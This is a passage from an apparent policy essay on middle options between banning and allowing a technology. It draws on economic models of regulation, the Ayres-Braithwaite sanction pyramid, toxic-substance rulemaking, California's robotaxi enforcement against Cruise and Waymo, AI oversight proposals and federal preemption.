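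They regard the quota as a model of the regulatory sandbox. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of fintech sandbox, and Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The result supports limits that regulators enforce and revise, but it gives little support to a sandbox that only relaxes the rules for its members.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

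Many regulators cannot limit a product's scale but can approve it and later withdraw it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model this as two phases. Before launch, the company pays for tests. After launch, evidence keeps arriving from ordinary use at no direct cost, though a bad product does damage in the meantime. The best policy has three cutoffs for the regulator's confidence that the product is good. During testing, the company should give up if confidence falls to the lowest cutoff and launch the product if it rises to the highest. The cutoff for withdrawal lies between them, so a product can rightly stay on sale at a level of confidence too low to have justified its launch.

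In Henry and colleagues' model, a company earns the same profit whether its product is good or bad. With no regulation, it would launch at once and never withdraw. They compare three remedies: liability for harm, a regulator who can withdraw products, and a regulator who controls both approval and withdrawal. The right mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

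If the company captures the whole benefit, the regulator only needs to make it pay for the whole harm. If a little of the benefit goes to others, the company would test too much without liability, because it gains from success without bearing the harm of failure. The regulator should use liability to discourage the excess testing and keep approval and withdrawal at their ideal cutoffs. If much of the benefit goes to others, the company tests too little, so the regulator should remove liability, and approve more readily and withdraw less readily than would otherwise be ideal.

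That ranking roughly fits American practice. Ordinary consumer products get little review before sale and are regulated mainly through liability. Drugs need clinical trials, and lawsuits over them are rarer. Aircraft are in between, with lenient certification and substantial liability. A drug takes on average twelve years to get from its first laboratory tests to approval, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then used their power of withdrawal as intended and grounded the model, but the evidence that led them to do so came from the crashes.

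So a regulator who can only approve or withdraw still has something like a middle option, which is to approve now and withdraw later if the news is bad. This works best when bad news arrives gradually, as in the main version of this model and the first row of the table above. It does little against a harm that arrives all at once.

### Waiting for evidence or preparing to use it

In 2025 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research group that applies economics to law, advised the White House's science office to practice "strategic forbearance" on AI. Agencies would enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, gather evidence, and write rules for AI later. ICLE's argument rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It holds that a regulator who waits can still regulate, while an early rule imposes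 costs that can't be recovered and prevents the experiments that would have shown which rule was needed.

The same argument can favor early restriction, because option value comes from taking whichever step is easier to reverse. Regulators lose little by waiting if a company can withdraw its product next month, but if the release is permanent, waiting also removes the option of preventing it.

ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred the FAA from writing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. But the FAA still licensed launches and investigated accidents, operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent, and injured people could still sue. The flights carried small numbers of volunteers, so an accident would have been limited in scale. ICLE credits the law with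 the growth of a commercial space industry, including reusable rockets, although NASA was also paying companies to carry cargo and crew in those years. The Act is a good precedent for postponing detailed rules but a poor one for having no intermediate powers, because it left several in place.

ICLE itself recommends waivers, pilot programs and conditional approvals, with examples of how they succeed and fail. The FDA now lets makers of medical software that learns from new data describe their planned changes in advance, so they don't need a new review for each one. Carmakers have had less success. Federal vehicle standards assume a human driver, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can grant limited exemptions for cars that are at least as safe. General Motors applied for one for a self-driving car in January 2018. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment and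 still had not decided when the company withdrew its application in 2020.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also oppose heavy regulation of AI for now, but they doubt that a government that simply waits for evidence will be able to use it when it comes. Hiring scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. They argue that a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They want companies to report to the government on their most capable models, independent auditors to check the companies' safety policies, and legal protection for employees who disclose serious risks. They also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

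They would have governments spend almost without limit on this because they think AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. They concede that most of the preparation would be redundant if progress stalled, and readers who find such a change unlikely have less reason to accept the budget. Their claim that the burden on companies is light has better support. A federal reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

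Such information is valuable even to a regulator who can only ban or allow. In the ten-period example, suppose developers must report their test results before release, and the tests catch half of all harmful technologies and never raise a false alarm. Allowing whatever passes is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the regulator no longer has to ban everything. Tests that catch only 22 percent of harmful technologies are just about enough to justify allowing those that pass. Requiring disclosure can therefore partly make up for the lack of a trial, provided that tests before release help predict harm after it.

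ICLE disagrees most clearly with Winter and Bullock about state laws. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design and train models, because fifty sets of definitions are expensive and one strict state can set the standard for the whole country. Winter and Bullock consider state transparency laws a decent substitute for a federal one, as long as the states keep them consistent.

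### Removing the middle on purpose

A superior may also take away the middle option to get more evidence, as in Szalay's example. His full model, in which the expert can choose any point on a line, gives much less support to a ban-or-allow choice than the example does.

In the full model, the employer does best to forbid only a band around the point that an uninformed expert would choose and allow everything else, including both extremes. In a worked case where every state of the world is equally likely, the band covers about 4.5 percent of the line. When 99 percent of the probability lies at the two ends, it covers about 17 percent. The employer should forbid everything except the extremes only when even more of the probability lies at the ends. On the stringency scale, a 4.5 percent band around the midpoint runs from about 0.48 to 0.52, so a regulator could still choose 0.3 or 0.7.

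The restriction also works only on experts who care moderately about getting the right answer. An expert who hardly cares won't investigate even when compromise is ruled out, and one who cares a great deal will investigate even when it is allowed. The employer must be unable to restore the compromise after the expert reports. Szalay thinks this holds for judges, because nobody can rewrite the law for each trial. It is less certain for an agency whose legislature may amend its statute.

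Unlike that model, *Constraining to Motivate* (Liu, 2021) focuses on officials' careers. An official chooses among the status quo, a moderate reform and a radical reform. Some officials share their superior's aims, and others always prefer the status quo. The superior sees the choice but not its results, then keeps or replaces the official. An official who correctly recommends the status quo therefore looks like one who never wanted reform. If investigating is too burdensome, both kinds of official choose the moderate reform without doing so and keep their jobs.

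Removing the status quo changes this, even though nobody was choosing it. The moderate reform becomes the least ambitious option, so the superior can reasonably replace anyone who picks it. An official who shares the superior's aims can then propose the radical reform without investigating, choose the moderate reform and be dismissed, or investigate and choose the radical reform only when it is right. Removing the moderate reform can also make such an official investigate, because only the radical reform then keeps the official's job safe. Removing the radical reform never helps, because the moderate reform stays safe and the official loses the only option that would have made investigating worthwhile.

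Liu's formulas give the amount of investigation each restriction can induce. The table assumes that a radical reform is three times as far from the status quo as a moderate one, that each extreme is right 20 percent of the time, and that the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the distance, as in the threshold model.

| Option removed | Highest cost at which the official investigates, if the job is worth 3 | The same, if the job is worth 3.9 |
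|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Status quo | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| Moderate reform | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Radical reform | Never investigates | Never investigates |

Neither restriction is always better. When both would make the official investigate, the superior generally gains more from removing the status quo if the status quo is unlikely to be right, and more from removing the moderate reform if the status quo is likely to be right. Removing the status quo can lead to an investigation but doesn't guarantee one, because officials might all keep choosing the moderate reform and the superior might keep retaining them.

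Liu applies the idea to China's "experimental points", where local officials had authority to carry out reforms and could not leave things as they were. Geography, investment and support from Beijing also contributed to their success, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it. Still, they suggest an alternative for a legislature that wants a timid agency to investigate. It can take away the option of doing nothing, for example by setting a deadline for issuing some rule, and leave the intermediate rules available.

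Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, conclude the opposite, that the employer can never do better than to leave every option open. In their model, exactly one action is right in each state of the world, and all the others are equally wrong. No compromise is roughly right in every state, so the safest action is the one most likely to be right. Forbidding it would make the expert investigate more, but the employer would lose more in the cases where that action was right than it would gain from the extra investigation.

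An employer choosing an expert hires one who is less certain than the employer about which policy is right. If the employer puts the odds in favor of one of two policies at four to one, the best expert starts at two to one. This expert favors the same policy but investigates more than one who shares the employer's confidence. The disagreement with Szalay comes down to how bad a compromise can be. If a moderate rule is never far wrong, an official can choose it without investigating, so forbidding it may help. If a half measure achieves nothing, as with a quarantine that covers half of the infected, officials have no such safe choice, and forbidding it is pointless.

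In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) find a reason for a gap in the options that doesn't depend on effort. In their model, a company's headquarters lets a local manager decide how much to invest. The manager knows the right amount but always wants to invest more. Headquarters doesn't know how likely each amount is to be right, so it looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The best rule always permits one low default and always forbids the amounts just above it. Sometimes it also permits a higher range, with limits that headquarters draws at random.

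If the right amount to invest lies between 0 and 1 and the manager wants to invest 0.5 more than that, the default is about 0.41 and amounts between the default and about 0.59 are forbidden. Without this forbidden band, the manager would invest slightly more than the default even when a small investment was right. The band forces the manager to make a large jump to go above the default, which is attractive only when the right amount is fairly high. A staged permit system works similarly when a company must clear a hurdle before a big expansion.

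This result depends on the random draw, however. If headquarters must announce one fixed set of options, it can do no better than to leave the manager free when the bias is 0.5 or less, and to fix the amount at 0.5 when the bias is larger. Few governments could draw lots to decide how far a company may expand, so the result is weak support for gaps in real regulation. A ban-or-allow regulator also could not fix the amount at 0.5, because that is a middle option.

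### Which conditions AI regulators meet

The case for trials depends on a smaller release doing less harm and on someone being able to withdraw the product. Both conditions often hold for an AI model that a company runs on its own computers. Bad medical advice from a chatbot does roughly a tenth as much damage with a tenth as many users, and the company can limit who uses the model or switch it off. Neither condition holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Limiting the number of users also doesn't reduce the harm from some kinds of misuse, since a single user might be enough to cause it. Winter and Bullock note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that a sudden public release of a similar model would probably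 have been legal.

A quota needs a stable measure of progress in development, and AI lacks one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the two amounts aren't fully comparable, but the episode shows how soon a fixed threshold can miss capable models. Winter and Bullock would have an agency define the covered models and update the definition, which comes close to a quota that the regulator adjusts as its beliefs change.

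An agency needs information to update its belief. Henry and colleagues assume that test results are public. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that developers learn privately, which is closer to the truth for AI. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice calls for more detailed reports, some of which go to the European AI Office. Winter and Bullock write that state governments generally lack the means to handle confidential technical reports. The federal reporting rule no longer exists.

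Removing the options between banning and allowing AI models is useful only under conditions that are hard to meet, though one of them may well hold. Legislators can support a transparency law as a compromise without knowing how dangerous the models are, so forbidding such laws might push some of them to find out. But if Congress overrode state AI laws, it would do so to spare companies from conflicting rules rather than to make officials investigate, so any such gain would be accidental. If a state could neither set conditions on a model nor ban it, its officials would have less reason to investigate because they could not act on what they found.

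A ban-or-allow rule is better suited to a body that tests models before release. Such a body can learn a good deal before it decides, but if it can attach conditions, a cautious official could approve a model with a few standard ones and avoid a hard judgment. Requiring a plain yes or no would give the official more reason to test thoroughly. However, the body would also reject some models that would have been safe with conditions and approve others that needed them.

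## Why a sanction that is too severe often goes unused

A rule has little effect if the regulator won't act when a company breaks it. When the only penalty would close the company, a regulator tends to save that penalty for disasters, so the company can break the rule in small ways without consequence.

### Why a severe threat is hard to believe

Suppose a robotaxi company gains 2 by skimping on a safety measure, and this does 5 in harm to other people. The regulator can revoke the company's permit, but that would cost the company 1,000 and everyone else 100 in lost rides, lost jobs and legal fees. Because revoking the permit would cost everyone else 100 to prevent a harm of 5, the regulator doesn't do it. The company expects this, so it skimps.

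Now suppose the regulator can also impose a fine of 10 that costs 3 to collect. Collecting it is worthwhile if doing so prevents the same harm next time. Even if the regulator catches only half of the violations, the company expects to pay 5 for each one, more than it gains, so it complies. The fine is one hundredth as large as the loss of the permit, but it works because the regulator would impose it.

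In theory a regulator could do without the fine. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment. In this example, the threat of revocation deters the company if it sees more than one chance in 500 of losing its permit. But the regulator would then occasionally have to revoke a permit over a violation worth 5, at a net loss of 95, and nothing would force it to follow through. Few regulators can commit to that, because riders, employees and legislators will all ask for mercy.

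Severity also makes each case harder to win. A company fighting for its existence will spend almost any amount on lawyers, so the regulator needs stronger proof and more staff. The company has more reason to hide evidence. Once it has done something that could get its permit revoked, the threat of revocation gives it no reason to avoid doing something worse.

After an accident makes the news, the regulator may take more blame for doing nothing than for closing the company. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic may therefore ignore many small violations and then shut a company down over the next one.

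### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's license, and finally revocation. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it. Most companies never get past persuasion, and a company that starts to cooperate moves back down.

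The upper layers of sanctions have much of their effect without being used. A company takes a polite request seriously if it expects a warning when it refuses and a fine when it ignores the warning. Each sanction must be close enough in severity to the one below it that the regulator would actually impose it. Without the middle layers, the only threat behind the request is revocation, which the company doesn't believe the regulator would carry out. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that if an agency's only sanction is drastic, using it against anyone but extreme offenders will be politically impossible.

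They wanted to keep the drastic sanction at the top, though. A company that faces nothing worse than a fine may treat fines as a cost of doing business.

The pyramid assumes that the regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly and can tell a company that won't comply from one that can't. Starting with persuasion is a bad idea when the first violation could kill many people. A company can also exploit the lower layers by promising improvements and delivering them late. These problems affect how quickly a regulator should escalate, but without middle layers, it can't escalate gradually.

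### Strict standards for toxic substances

Excessive severity can also discourage an agency from writing rules at all. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued that American agencies set standards for toxic substances that were too strict and, partly for that reason, set too few of them.

He began with five worker-safety standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and, for each, reported an estimated cost of preventing one cancer death.

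| Substance | Average cost for each cancer death prevented |
|---|---|
| Arsenic | $20.2 million |
| Benzene | $18.9 million |
| Coke-oven emissions | $4.5 million |
| Acrylonitrile, used in plastics | $3.5 million |
| Asbestos | Less than $200,000 |

Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs put the value of preventing a death between about $200,000 and $5 million. The arsenic and benzene standards cost roughly four times the top of that range for each death they prevented. The asbestos standard was much cheaper by this measure, and it accounted for almost 90 percent of the deaths that the five standards prevented.

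These are averages, and the last part of a reduction usually costs the most. The acrylonitrile standard cut the permitted exposure from 20 parts per million to 2. Mendeloff thought that preventing a death by going from 3 to 2 probably cost at least twice the average. So a person who would pay $3.5 million to prevent a death should prefer a limit somewhat above 2, and should support a limit of 2 only if the choice is between 2 and 20, as it is for a regulator without middle options.

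Meanwhile, most hazards had no standard. OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule that set no exposure limits. A federal research institute had recommended more than 30 new or lower limits that OSHA had not addressed. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate 55,000 existing chemicals but had written rules only for asbestos and two other groups of chemicals.

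The regulation of hazardous air pollutants is the closest match to a ban-or-allow choice. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list dangerous pollutants and then limit them enough to protect health "with an ample margin of safety", whatever the cost. Because scientists often can't identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, a literal reading might have required zero emissions, which could have closed entire industries. After scientists found that vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic, caused cancer in people, the EPA took almost three years to set a standard. The environmental lawyer David Doniger attributed the delay to the agency's reluctance either to ignore the law's wording or to shut down the industries. By 1981 the agency had regulated four air pollutants, listed three more, and was still studying 36 others.

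The pace barely improved, and by 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven. Congress then rewrote Section 112 and named 189 pollutants itself. It told the EPA to start with limits that the cleanest existing plants already met, and to address any remaining danger to health in a second stage. The agency issued nearly a hundred standards over roughly the next fifteen years.

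A less extreme first step was followed by many more rules, as Mendeloff's argument predicts. But Congress had also set deadlines and provided for states to set limits plant by plant if the EPA fell too far behind. Either change might have sped up the agency even without the milder standard.

Mendeloff attributed the delay to the fact that OSHA typically sought the strictest standard that would survive a lawsuit, which required a great deal of evidence each time. The acrylonitrile standard, which was less strict than was technically possible, was the only major OSHA rule that industry had not challenged in court. He therefore proposed that agencies issue more standards and make each one less strict.

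Suppose every substance kills 100 people and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. One standard that cuts exposure by 95 percent saves 95 people, while five standards that each cut it by 50 percent save 250. An agency would save more lives with mild standards even if it could issue only two of them in the time one strict standard takes. But this result depends on the hazards being similar. If one substance causes 90 of every 100 deaths, roughly asbestos's share of the deaths that OSHA's five standards prevented, a strict standard for that substance alone saves 85 or 86 of those 100 people, while mild standards for every substance save 50.

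### Other reasons for slow agencies

Mendeloff also gave several reasons for delay that had little to do with strictness. Both agencies were new and had spent time trying to write general policies on carcinogens. They were short of good scientists, and their officials were tempted to wait for better evidence. He thought the logic of his argument was strong but the evidence for it was much weaker.

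In 1989 OSHA tried something close to his proposal, setting new or lower limits for 376 substances in a single rule. Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too lax. This milder approach failed in 1992, when a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately.

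The Toxic Substances Control Act is a harder case for Mendeloff's argument, because it gave the EPA a wide range of measures, from warning labels to bans, and still produced few rules. In 1989 the EPA used the Act to ban most products containing asbestos. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a court overturned most of the ban. The Act required the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court found that the EPA had not properly examined milder measures. Middle options can therefore slow an agency down if it must rule out each one before choosing a stronger measure.

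Agencies often respond to a power that is hard to use by bargaining. The Act also let the EPA order companies to test their chemicals, but industry representatives said the procedure was so demanding that the agency could manage only two or three test rules a year. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer for the chemical manufacturers, said this part of the law would "work only to the extent it isn't used". He expected informal agreements to produce far more test results than formal rules. The EPA relied on such agreements for several years, until a federal court ruled in 1984 that they could not replace the rules the Act called for.

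### Robotaxis under the 2018 rules

The California DMV also bargained when its formal sanctions were too severe. From April 2018, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* let the department suspend or revoke a company's permit for commercial driverless service if the company let its insurance lapse, gave misleading information in its application, failed to report a change in the application within ten days, or broke any other provision on deployment. The department normally had to give 30 days' notice, but it could suspend a permit immediately if it found the vehicles unsafe or if the company had misrepresented safety information.

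So a company could face the same two sanctions for a late form as for a dangerous car. The one narrow exception was that if federal regulators had an open recall of some vehicles, the DMV could suspend only those.

The DMV had more flexibility when granting permits, since each one specified where a company could drive. Until November 2025, for example, Waymo was restricted in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. When a company asked to expand, the DMV could decide how far, but the rules gave it no power to shrink the area after a violation.

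As many as 58 companies held permits to test with a driver at one time, and by June 2026 the DMV had acted against two, Pony.AI and Cruise. It revoked Pony.AI's permit after a 2021 crash but later allowed the company back on the road with a safety driver in the car. The DMV suspended Pony.AI a second time over safety violations and reinstated it at the end of the year, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Pony.AI has since moved its operations out of the state. In requiring a safety driver, the DMV reached a middle option by withdrawing a permit and then attaching a condition to its return.

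Smaller faults went without formal punishment. In 2025 a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno. The officers couldn't write a ticket because the law required a licensed person to receive it. That December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

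Suspending the permit would have been a strange response to a power cut because it would have ended the whole service. But the DMV's restraint doesn't prove that it wanted a milder sanction and lacked one. Across the United States, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Given that record, even a regulator with every possible power might have left the companies alone.

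### Cruise, from a voluntary cut to a suspension

The clearest evidence that the DMV wanted a middle option is that it negotiated a halving of Cruise's fleet in August 2023. Blocked streets prompted the deal, within days of the state utilities commission's decision to let Cruise run its commercial service around the clock. One car had also collided with a fire truck.

The deal was quick and kept part of the service running. But a voluntary cut requires no published findings, gives the company no order to appeal, and sets no legal test for when the fleet may grow again. It also works only while the company would rather agree than test whether the regulator will carry out its threat. Halving the fleet roughly halves the number of blocked streets but doesn't make the remaining cars drive better.

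On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met with the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. The video it showed ended at the first stop, and the company didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Eleven days later, the DMV acted against two of Cruise's three permits.

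The DMV suspended Cruise's permit, although the committee's hearing paper says that it was "revoked". The *Order of Suspension* (2023) told Cruise to stop commercial driverless operations until it had shown that it had corrected the faults. The order said that the car's second movement suggested Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and that the company's silence about that movement had made it harder for the department to judge the vehicles' safety. The DMV also suspended driverless testing in a second *Order of Suspension*, reasoning that the test cars might have the same weakness, although the car in the crash had been running under the commercial permit.

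According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the third permit, for testing with a safety driver, remained valid. Cruise could have kept working on its software with people at the wheel. Because the state issued a separate permit for each stage, the DMV could move a company back a stage without banning it from the roads, even under the 2018 rules. But it could not let the driverless service continue at a smaller scale or away from busy streets.

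The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits. Its owner, General Motors, decided in late 2024 to stop funding the robotaxi business and confirmed in February 2025 that the passenger service would not return. It kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its own cars. Cruise could in principle have ended the suspension by fixing its faults, but the service closed before that happened. General Motors had its own commercial reasons for closing a costly business.

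The lack of middle options seems to have mattered more in August than in October. In August the DMV wanted a smaller fleet but had no power to order one, so it improvised. By October it had evidence that Cruise had withheld safety information. A partial limit is of little use to a regulator that can't trust a company's reports, because the regulator relies partly on those reports to judge whether the limit is enough. The DMV might therefore have suspended the permits even with wider powers.

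A firmer response in August might have prevented the crash. A formal order could have required Cruise to show how its cars behaved around emergencies before it expanded its fleet again. But the cars' main fault that summer was stopping in the wrong places, and an order about that might not have uncovered the fault in October, which was moving again after a collision.

The utilities commission, whose authority over robotaxis overlapped with the DMV's, could also have provided a middle option. San Francisco had asked it to let the companies expand in increments and only after they met safety requirements, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023). The commission instead approved the full expansion, which added to the pressure on the DMV.

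### The 2026 rules

The California DMV explained in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) that it wanted "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that did not call for a full suspension. The committee noted that the new tools mirrored the voluntary steps Cruise took in 2023. The final text, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, took effect in stages from April 2026.

| Step | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
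|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal talks | Informal talks, with formal demands for information |
| Warning | No formal notice | Police notice of noncompliance |
| Fine | None | None |
| Partial restriction | Only vehicles under an open federal recall | Limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather and hours, or a required human on board |
| Suspension or revocation | Yes | Yes |

The DMV can also impose restrictions that aren't on the list. It normally has to give 30 days' notice of a restriction, as it does for a suspension, and the company can ask for a hearing first. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

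To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The informal cut of 2023 included no such legal route back to full service. The DMV still has to judge evidence that comes largely from the company. The new rules give it more information, since companies must now report each quarter how often their cars get stuck in traffic, and the DMV can restrict a permit if a company doesn't answer its questions.

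The rules also divide entry into stages. A company developing ordinary cars must test them for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one, and for another 50,000 miles without a driver before it can offer a commercial driverless service. A slow vehicle, such as a small driverless delivery vehicle, needs 10,000 miles at each stage. A heavy truck needs 500,000, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. The 2018 rules set no mileage requirements.

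The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the agency took the 50,000-mile figure from the test data of companies that had already won driverless permits. The figure therefore describes what successful applicants did and can't show on its own that a car is safe. If a car caused an injury once every million miles on average, a 50,000-mile test would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. The DMV says it won't rely on mileage alone, and applicants must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe.

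Gaining more powers also made the DMV more permissive in one respect. The old rules banned driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds. The new rules allow heavy driverless trucks on approved routes, but keep them off most local streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less and still ban them from carrying hazardous materials or bulk liquids. So a middle option can replace a ban as well as inaction. The truck drivers' union, the Teamsters (2026), sued in August to have the truck regulations repealed, arguing that the DMV had not studied the consequences or consulted the public properly.

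Since July 1, 2026, police have had a step near the bottom of the pyramid. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine. The committee pointed out that human drivers pay for their tickets and eventually lose their licenses if they get enough of them, while the rules don't specify what the DMV must do about a notice.

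In the Los Angeles Times story *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said that the department reviews each notice and decides what the company has to fix, and that repeated noncompliance may lead to a restriction or a suspension. The notice therefore works mainly as information for the regulator. Whether it also deters companies depends on how readily the DMV imposes those penalties, since neither is automatic.

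The California Legislature considered fines in a 2023–2024 bill, *CA AB3061*, which would have required the DMV to fine companies that broke its reporting rules. The bill would also have required the department to suspend or revoke a company's permit while investigating a reporting violation. This would have recreated the problem that fines solve, because the DMV would have had a strong reason not to open an investigation if doing so meant closing the service.

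### Waymo's freeway order

Waymo had responded to its cars driving into freeway construction zones before the DMV's November 2026 order against it. In May, after several incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo took its cars off freeways and then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. Waymo said that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The company resumed freeway rides later in the year.

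The fix didn't work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame where crews were working, though nobody was hurt. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The DMV's order took effect on November 11.

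The order covers Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

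This sequence resembles the pyramid. The company stopped freeway rides and corrected its software, the problem returned, and the regulator imposed a formal limit while keeping suspension in reserve. The DMV's explanation is also consistent with the pyramid. Its spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier "restrictions and corrective actions" in May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). It is unclear from that wording whether the DMV had required the earlier limits or only agreed to them.

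The DMV faced a problem similar to the one in August 2023, with cars obstructing people doing dangerous work, but it could now issue an order that fitted the problem. The change in the rules explains why the two responses took different legal forms, but its effect on what happened on the roads is harder to judge. Under the old rules, the DMV might have suspended Waymo's whole permit, done nothing, or negotiated another voluntary pause, with very different consequences for riders and road crews. Waymo was also larger and more popular than Cruise had been, and the incidents were less shocking than the October crash. To separate the effect of the new powers from these differences, researchers would need to compare several regulators that gained similar powers at different times.

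A negotiated pause is quite plausible, because Waymo stopped its freeway rides even in places that the order didn't reach. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company paused them all, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In the short run, the voluntary pause kept Waymo's cars off freeways just as the order did. But Waymo can end its own pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin when it thinks its cars are ready, whereas in California it must first convince the DMV.

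## How preemption can leave a government able to ban but not to regulate

The California DMV rewrote its own rules when it needed milder sanctions than a suspension. A state or town can't do that when a higher government's law has taken away its middle options. How much power it loses depends on the kind of preemption. In one unusual case, it can still ban but can't set conditions.

### Floors, ceilings and empty ceilings

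Suppose the federal government sets a rule for some activity at 0.3 on the stringency scale. If the rule is a floor, a state loses only the options below 0.3. If the rule is a ceiling, the state can in practice choose only 0.3, since a laxer state rule would have no effect. If Congress forbids state rules and no federal agency writes one, the only option left is 0, no rule at all. And if federal law stops a state from setting conditions on the activity but not from banning it, the state can choose only 0 or 1, no rule or a ban.

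The table shows what two states would choose in each case if each state's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal, as in the threshold model.

| Federal law | Options left to a state | Choice if its ideal is 0.4 | Choice if its ideal is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Floor at 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling at 0.3 | 0.3 in practice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
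| Conditions displaced, ban still allowed | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last arrangement leads these two similar states to opposite extremes. The power to ban still helps the stricter state, which loses 0.16 by banning and would lose 0.36 if it had to allow the activity. But it would do better under the federal ceiling, where it loses 0.09. Only states with ideals above 0.65 or below 0.15 would prefer a choice between a ban and no regulation to the federal ceiling.

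Statutes often override some kinds of state regulation but not others. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the federal rule on water quality as an example of a floor, because it lets states set stricter standards, and the federal pesticide law as an example of a ceiling, because it overrides state laws on labels. Yet the pesticide law lets states restrict or ban the sale of a pesticide. A state can't require a stronger warning on the label, but it can ban the product. It can also limit who may use the product, so it keeps some middle options.

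### The argument over uniform rules

Buzbee argues that a ceiling does more harm than narrowing the range of options would alone. A floor leaves state agencies, state legislatures and courts free to act, and these bodies have different incentives and ways of gathering information. For instance, a court hearing an injury claim may take evidence that no agency has asked for. A ceiling shuts out all these bodies, even if the federal regulator is slow or is influenced by the industry it regulates.

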